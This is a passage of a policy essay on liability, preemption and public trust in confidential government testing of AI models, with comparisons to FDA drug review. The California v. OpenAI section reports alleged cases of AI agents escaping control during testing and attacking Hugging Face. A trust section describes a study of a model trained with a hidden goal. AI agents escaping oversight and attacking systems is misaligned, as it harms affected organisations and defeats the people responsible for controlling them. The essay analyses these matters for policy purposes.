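Under *Albrecht*, a company's defence may depend on what a confidential file contains. Suppose a drug company knows of 12 cases of liver failure but tells the FDA about only six when it proposes a warning. The FDA refuses because the evidence is weak. A patient whose liver fails later can argue that the refusal doesn't protect the company, since the agency never saw the other six cases. If the company had sent all 12 and the FDA had still refused, the company would probably win.

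Timing also matters, because a company can usually strengthen a warning on its own only if it has new information, which includes a new analysis of old data. Patients' lawyers therefore look for what the company learned after approval but before their client was hurt, while the company's lawyers look for proof that the FDA had already considered the same evidence.

This gives drug companies a legal reason to be candid, on top of the criminal penalties for hiding a danger. It also means lawyers for injured patients need to see the files.

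Courts can usually order a company to hand over relevant documents even if they are confidential. That is how the rofecoxib death counts became public. In 2009 Swaroop Vedula and three colleagues used documents from lawsuits over the epilepsy drug gabapentin to examine 20 trials of its unapproved uses. Journals had published 12 of the trials, eight of them with a main outcome that differed from the one in the protocol. The researchers couldn't have checked these trials against FDA reviews, the method that exposed the antidepressant trials, because the FDA doesn't publish reviews of uses it hasn't approved.

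Lawsuits are an unreliable way to inform the public, though. They start after people have been hurt, and companies often settle on terms that keep the documents private. Reuters' 2019 series *Hidden Injustice* examined 115 of the largest groups of defective-product cases in federal courts and found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of them.

### Michigan's experiment with immunity

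Michigan protected drug companies more than any other state. Under a 1995 law, a company was not liable for harm from a drug if the FDA had approved the drug and it carried the approved label. The law made an exception for companies that bribed officials or intentionally withheld required information, if the FDA would otherwise have refused or withdrawn approval.

*Buckman* made the exception for withheld information very hard to use. In 2004 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati, whose region includes Michigan, held that patients could use the exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. The appeals court in New York disagreed two years later, in a suit by Michigan patients over the diabetes drug Rezulin. The Supreme Court split four to four in 2008 and left both rulings standing, so a patient's chances depended partly on which federal court heard the case. In 2011 a Michigan appeals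 court held that the law also barred the state's attorney general from recovering public money spent on rofecoxib.

Michigan repealed the law in December 2023, and the repeal took effect in February 2024.

There seems to be no good study of whether the immunity made drugs more dangerous or companies less careful. Such a study would be hard to do because companies sell the same pills with the same labels in every state and could still be sued in the other 49. Supporters hoped the law would attract drug companies. Pfizer closed its Ann Arbor research campus in 2007, with the loss of about 2,100 jobs, but the closure was part of a worldwide reorganisation and is weak evidence either way. The effect on access to the courts is better documented, since Michigan patients lost claims that people in other states could bring over the same drug.

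### What a voluntary AI review is worth in court

AI developers have much weaker grounds for preemption than Medtronic had. No federal statute displaces state injury claims over AI models, and neither CAISI nor the NSA approves a model or imposes requirements on it. Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no licence. A government decision to leave something unregulated doesn't usually block lawsuits either. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let a widower sue an engine maker over a missing propeller guard, even though the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided not to.

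A developer could argue that the federal AI framework overrides state liability law, but a judge would probably be reluctant to agree. Honda won with a similar argument in 2000, when the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety systems. A developer might say that the White House has likewise chosen a light, voluntary scheme, and that state jury verdicts would undermine it. But the car regulators made their choice in a published rule under a safety statute, while the AI framework is unpublished and has no obvious statute behind it.

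Compliance defences don't fit voluntary testing well either. Florida law, for example, presumes that a product is not defective if it met a relevant government safety standard, but only if the standard was mandatory for selling the product. A developer can sell a model without a CAISI test.

A developer could use pre-deployment review as evidence that it was careful. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's June lawsuit has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability. In a negligence case, the jury asks what a careful company would have done, so evidence that the government spent weeks attacking the model's safeguards would help the defence, especially if the company fixed what the testers found. It would help less against a strict liability claim, under which a company can be liable for a defective product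 even if it was careful.

OpenAI has already used government testing this way when lobbying politicians. In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, the company wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter cited OpenAI's commitment to work with CAISI on evaluations. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, objects that voluntary work with CAISI is not the same as complying with a regulation. The objection seems right, because CAISI doesn't set a standard that developers have to meet. California accepted only a small part of the proposal. SB 53 lets officials recognise equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents, but not for the law's other duties.

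Using a confidential test in court would also put its confidentiality at risk. If a developer tells a jury that CAISI tested its model, the other side will want to know what CAISI found. A court could probably order the developer to hand over its copy of the report, though the judge may restrict who can read it. Getting records or testimony from CAISI itself is harder, because federal agencies can often refuse in private lawsuits, and the government could withhold classified NSA results altogether. If the jury can't hear the result, the judge may also exclude evidence that the test took place.

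As of early December 2026, no court is publicly known to have dismissed a claim because of a confidential government test of an AI model, or to have treated such a test as proof of care.

### Bills that trade protection for testing or disclosure

Legislators have proposed giving developers some of the protection that voluntary review doesn't provide. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 but Congress has not passed, would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. In return, a developer would have to publish a model card and the main instructions that govern the model's behaviour, and could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety. A confidential submission would not qualify a developer for this protection, which also would not cover reckless conduct.

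A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let private bodies overseen by the state certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. The certifiers would have competed for developers' business, and a developer could have looked for a lenient one. The bill stalled in a Senate committee.

An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, offered developers the most protection from liability for the fewest obligations. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable even for a disaster that killed 100 people or did $1 billion of damage, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill did not require anyone to test the model or check the report's accuracy. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. By October Illinois did have a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)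 groups with California's and New York's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The debate in Congress has mostly been about overriding state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the bill covers state laws "related to AI development" and would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act through fiscal 2035. That act already protects companies from lawsuits over sharing cyber threat information, but not over dangerous products.

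A federal bill that displaced only state laws like SB 53 would leave ordinary injury claims alone. But if Congress barred state "requirements" on AI development, a developer could cite *Riegel* to argue that a jury verdict is also a requirement. Congress can prevent this by adding a sentence that preserves injury claims.

Senate negotiators discussed a more demanding bargain in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block a release, subject to appeal in federal court, and override state AI laws. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and they had published no text. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that one option they considered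 would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. Such a system would be much more like drug approval, and a developer that passed review would have a much better argument for preemption.

The Senate's bipartisan AI safety talks had stalled by 29 September, when Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills, one of which would require outside audits, had reached the House floor by mid-September.

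Two Democratic plans followed on 7 October. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a framework that includes a federal role in testing AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). A House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). None of these federal proposals is known to have become law.

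### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old, general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law forbids public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

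The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company repay money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant per violation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be just $400,000. But courts can count misleading statements separately. California won $302 million that way from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, an implant the FDA had cleared for sale.

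OpenAI responded that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company pointed to its detailed technical report, a separate independent report, and stronger safeguards. It didn't cite any testing by CAISI or AISI in the statements that news outlets quoted.

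The state's opening account of the case doesn't mention government tests or safety filings either. It relies on the attack, OpenAI's public assurances and what the company told investigators. The state also didn't sue directly under SB 53, although it could use a breach of another law to show that a business practice was unlawful. Watchdogs had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In September, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but hadn't published them for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In February, OpenAI had disputed an earlier allegation about GPT-5.3 Codex (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*).

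A good pre-release test might not have helped OpenAI much, because the agents escaped during the company's own experiments, with safeguards deliberately removed, while government testers mostly examine models intended for customers. OpenAI also can't use a test to rebut the charge that it misled people. If a developer advertises that the government tested its model but omits the bad result, the test becomes evidence against the developer.

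California is also using the lawsuit to get facts. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company can resist requests for documents in both an investigation and a lawsuit, but in a lawsuit a judge is already supervising the exchange and can penalise a party that holds back. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information with the attorney general's office.

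In October, Texas asked a court to go further and require OpenAI to get approval for new models from a court-appointed expert (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). If Texas wins that order, a state judge will have put one company under a system closer to FDA approval than anything the federal government has created for the whole industry.

### Does protection encourage candour or carelessness?

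Developers have a reasonable worry that a candid report could be used against them in court. Suppose a company tells CAISI that its model sometimes helps people attack a water system, then releases the model with safeguards, and somebody gets past them. The report is now evidence that the company knew about the danger. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to disclose less next time or run fewer tests.

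Companies already face this legal risk when they speak candidly in public. On 12 November four nonprofits prepared a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that draws heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said about AI risk. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The law requires companies to tell investors about such risks, but it doesn't require them to write frank safety reports for the government. Legal protection could make them more willing to write them.

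Ending a developer's liability once its model passes review could also weaken its reasons to be careful. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its model does has a reason to look for dangers that government testers might miss. The Supreme Court similarly noted in *Wyeth* that the FDA has limited resources and that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards and push companies to disclose them. This concern is stronger for AI, since the government reviewers have a few weeks and no complete list of the developer's tests. A lawsuit may be the only way for outsiders to obtain internal results that a developer never submitted to anyone.

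The threat of lawsuits can also make companies overcautious. A drug company might add so many warnings that doctors stop reading them, and an AI developer might delay a useful model or make it refuse harmless requests. This overcaution is a reason to make courts judge safety sensibly, but it doesn't show that reviewers would judge it better in a confidential 30-day review.

The law can protect safety reporting without shielding the product from liability. American aviation does something like this. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional safety violation can usually avoid a penalty, and people suing over a crash can't use the accident investigators' official conclusions as evidence, although they can use the underlying facts. The White House's AI task force moved in a similar direction when it urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents,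 according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

For pre-release tests, a law could similarly bar plaintiffs from using a voluntary submission as an admission of fault, while letting them obtain the company's original test records and sue over the harm. A developer that withheld a relevant result would lose this protection. Enforcing that condition would require a record of exactly what the government received and when, and courts would need access to it. Courts would also have to let injured people prove that the developer withheld something. Otherwise, the condition could be as hard to use as Michigan's exception was after *Buckman*.

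## What secret review does to public trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill separates trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude people have towards a person or institution, which is trustworthy if it is honest, competent and reliable at the task in question. O'Neill thinks that aiming for more trust in general is a mistake. Bernard Madoff's investors trusted him, and he stole their money. It is better for people to trust only those who deserve it, which requires evidence they can assess.

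A confidential review can raise trust without giving the public any of that evidence. If the reviewers are good, people's confidence in them will be justified, but only by luck.

### How the FDA's reputation gives its approvals force

Few people who take a prescription drug have read the FDA's review of it. They rely on the agency's reputation. Daniel Carpenter's 2010 book *Reputation and Power* argues that the FDA's power comes from its reputation as much as from its statutes. Doctors prescribe an approved drug and insurers pay for it, mostly without checking the trials themselves.

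In Carpenter's account, some audiences judge an agency by its results, and others by its scientific skill, its concern for the people it protects or the fairness of its procedures. The FDA earned much of its standing by holding up thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. From 1960 its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more evidence about the drug. A newspaper made Kelsey famous in July 1962, and Congress strengthened the agency's powers that October. Drug companies know that the FDA may refuse to approve their drugs, and the public has reason to give its approval some weight.

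A strong reputation also has drawbacks. An agency that fears a highly publicized mistake may delay a useful drug, or be slow to admit that a drug it approved is dangerous. An agency can also keep its reputation after the quality of its work declines, which is a concern after the FDA's staff cuts in 2025.

CAISSI's reputation is mostly among AI companies, a much smaller audience than the public. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office calls the team a trusted resource for America's top AI innovators. Those companies see the testers' findings, so their opinion has some value, although they also benefit from having friendly testers. The public has never seen CAISSI stop a release, and officials reportedly told it in June to pause its public reports. It will struggle to build a reputation like the FDA's if outsiders can't see its work.

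### What "the government tested it" leaves out

Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are unsafe and that review detects six of them. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose also that reviewers never flag a safe model, and that a finding either stops a release or has no effect.

| How often a finding stops a release | Models released | Unsafe models released | Chance that a released model is unsafe |
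|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Half the time | 97 | 7 | 7.2% |
| Always | 94 | 4 | 4.3% |

In general, if u is the share of models that are unsafe, d the share of unsafe models that review detects, and s the share of findings that stop a release, the chance that a released model is unsafe is

u(1 − ds) / (1 − uds).

The benefit of a review depends only on the product of d, the share of unsafe models the reviewer detects, and s, the share of those the reviewer stops. A reviewer who detects 60% of unsafe models and stops half of those does as much good as one who detects 30% and stops them all. So people need to know both numbers, and an announcement that the government tested a model doesn't include either.

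Voluntary review adds another unknown. If the makers of five of the ten unsafe models decline to submit them, reviewers will detect only three of the other five. Even if all three stay off the market, 7.2% of released models will be unsafe, the same share as when officials ignore half of what their testers find.

People also can't easily learn from experience whether review findings stop releases. In a year with 20 releases, they should expect two unsafe models if findings never stop a release and about one if findings always do. And an unsafe model may go years without causing visible harm.

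A government could estimate how often its testers catch flaws by planting some in models and counting how many they find. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had four teams look for it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its training data, did not. A government could publish its testers' score in such a trial without revealing a flaw in any real product, though planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

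### What Americans tell pollsters

Large majorities of Americans want someone outside the company to check powerful AI models, though how large depends on the question asked (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026; Verasight, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026; Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Poll and sample | What the question asked about | Answer |
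|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June | Government experts testing the most advanced models for national security risks before release | 59% support, 23% oppose |
| Same poll | Whether companies must submit those models for review or may choose to | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Same poll | Formal review before release, or relying mostly on companies' own tests; the question mentioned drug review | 68% formal review, 20% company tests |
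| Verasight, 1,690 adults, 18–19 June | Making companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Same poll | Requiring independent review of those systems before deployment | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Same poll | Letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk | 80% support |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults, released 30 September | Requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

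The AI Policy Institute favours stricter AI rules, and some of the alternatives in its poll questions sound unattractive, such as a government that steps in mainly after problems occur. But its paper *The AI Safety Majority* found 59% to 78% support for oversight across eight wordings. Support was lowest for national security testing, the closest of the eight to what CAISI does. Verasight's 89% probably overstates firm support, because its published answers include no "not sure" category, which 18% of voters chose in the AI Policy Institute's question about government testing.

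None of the poll questions in the table mentioned that test results might stay secret. The polls show support for compulsory testing and published results, but federal testing is voluntary and mostly confidential. A politician who cited the polls as support for the current scheme would be misreading them.

People also seem to want testers who are independent of the companies. In a Gallup survey, 72% said independent experts should conduct safety tests, and Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But the government doesn't automatically benefit from that distrust. In a poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling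 AI.

Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine if a model was safe. 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. By O'Neill's standard, having no opinion was sensible, given how little either side had published.

### Labels, seals and what people actually do

In 2023 Nicolas Scharowski and four colleagues surveyed 302 people to test whether certification labels for AI change people's minds, which a poll about hypothetical rules can't show. The labels raised trust and willingness to use the AI, especially in high-stakes situations. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the system worked.

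Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues got a more mixed result in a 2024 online experiment with several hundred participants. Seals did not generally raise trust in an AI system, but they did among people who trusted the institution that issued them. If that holds for government testing, CAISSI's name will mainly reassure people who already trust CAISSI or the administration behind it.

Both studies relied on what people said, which can differ from what they do. An AP-NORC (2026) survey found that daily use of AI chatbots rose from 6% of American adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026, even though scepticism about AI continued. People may use a product they distrust because it is convenient or because their employer expects it, so rising use is poor evidence that the public thinks AI is safe.

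Food safety offers better evidence on behaviour. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene, and that hygiene scores rose. They also found a drop in hospital stays for food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues later attributed it largely to an earlier salmonella outbreak. The grades therefore changed where people ate, but their health benefits are less certain. Food recalls also seem to affect behaviour. *Americans' Confidence in Food Safety Drops to New Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that more people are avoiding certain foods after recalls, though this too is self-reported. Customers can learn from grades and recalls which product has a problem, but they can't learn this from a secret AI review.

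A seal can even mislead. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification company, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was voluntary and fairly easy to get, so it was most useful to firms that needed to look respectable. AI developers that submit their models for review may well be more careful than those that don't, but if submitting were enough to earn public credit, careless developers would do it too.

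### Trust in the FDA has become partisan

Recent polls about the FDA are only a rough guide to what people think of its drug reviews, because they mostly cover vaccines and health advice, and people can trust an agency on some matters but not others. The *Health Information and Trust Polling Dashboard* from KFF, a health policy research group, shows that trust in the agency's vaccine information has declined since 2020. In a more recent KFF poll, 51% of the public had at least a fair amount of trust in the FDA, a share that had held steady. KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026) found that 56% had little or no confidence in federal health agencies' recommendations about childhood vaccine schedules.

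Trust also moved in opposite directions in the two parties, which the national average doesn't show. Between 2023 and 2025, trust in the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for vaccine information rose by about 10 points among Republicans and fell among Democrats, according to KFF. AP-NORC found a larger swing in trust in information from federal agencies generally. From 2024 to 2026, the share with at least moderate trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. The same information can't have become both much more and much less reliable, so at least one party's shift must have another explanation, presumably the change of president.

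Doubts about independence are more widely shared. In a 2025 KFF poll reported by WYDaily (2025), only 32% had at least some confidence that federal health agencies act without interference from outside interests. By January 2026, fewer than half of each political group (Democrats, Republicans and independents) were confident that the agencies act independently, according to KFF (2026). *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that trust in the CDC's recommendations had dropped from 77% to 50% in a year. In the same poll, 68% thought leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal health recommendations too much.

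When people doubt the FDA's motives, the agency can at least point them to published reviews and refusal letters, but CAISI has much less to show them.

### CAISSI and the White House

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The account, carried by ABC News, relies on two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff.

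The report fits earlier accounts. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October story by The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials. They would report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, whom the commerce secretary had invited to co-manage the centre six months earlier. The move would be a large change for CAISSI, which has roughly 30 staff according to CNN. It would also be easy to make because, as Transformer points out, CAISSI's responsibilities aren't set out in law.

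A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leadership needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. This is plausible, because the officials who ordered Fable 5 offline in June may not have known what CAISSI's testers had found, and a direct line to the White House could prevent that. Some people told the Associated Press that the move might also bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that President Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

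Critics fear that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, or favour some companies over others. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, argues that the order lets the administration pick winners and losers. The government's treatment of Anthropic makes the fear of favouritism easy to understand. According to KQ2, the defence secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A court later ruled against the designation, and the company worked closely with the White House during the case.

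There is no publicly known case of an altered finding or a biased test, but outsiders would struggle to detect one. A company that received a fair result also could not easily prove to a suspicious rival that it was fair.

The FDA isn't free of political control either, since the president appoints its commissioner and the health secretary can overrule it. In 2011 the secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, blocked the agency's plan to let girls under 17 buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. The commissioner publicly disagreed, and in 2013 a federal judge ruled that the decision was politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. The agency's independence failed, but the failure was public and a court could correct it. If a White House official softened a CAISSI report, the public would probably find out only from a leak. Separate assessors, such as the research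 centres proposed by the Federation of American Scientists, would make interference harder to hide from people inside government.

### When secrecy deserves trust

Secrecy alone doesn't make a reviewer untrustworthy. O'Neill has argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that publishing masses of information can leave people no better able to judge. Most readers couldn't assess a published browser exploit, but an attacker could use it immediately. Hickok, who otherwise criticises the executive order, accepts that classifying its benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

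The political theorist Dennis Thompson suggests that a democratic government may keep a secret if it openly debates and justifies the decision to keep it. Police can use unmarked cars, for example, because the public knows about the practice and can object. By this standard, there is a fair case for classifying the hacking threshold, because the public knows about it from a published order and can argue about it. The case for keeping the review framework unpublished is weaker, because people can't debate whether its terms need to be secret without knowing what kind of terms they are.

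The NSA and NIST, which now both have roles in AI review, have given the public reasons both to trust and to distrust secret expertise. In the 1970s NIST's predecessor adopted an encryption standard that IBM had designed with the NSA's advice. Neither IBM nor the NSA would fully explain some of the standard's internal tables, and critics suspected a back door. Around 1990 outside researchers published a powerful new attack on ciphers and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. One of IBM's designers later confirmed that the team had known about the attack and kept quiet to protect other systems. The secrecy had been justified, at least for the tables, though critics were right that the standard's key was too short.

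In 2006 NIST approved a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Researchers warned the next year that whoever chose its constants could have a secret way to predict its output. In 2013 news reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks said that the NSA had planted such a weakness, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. The experts had offered similar assurances in both cases, but outsiders spotted the danger in this one years before the leak because NIST had published the method.
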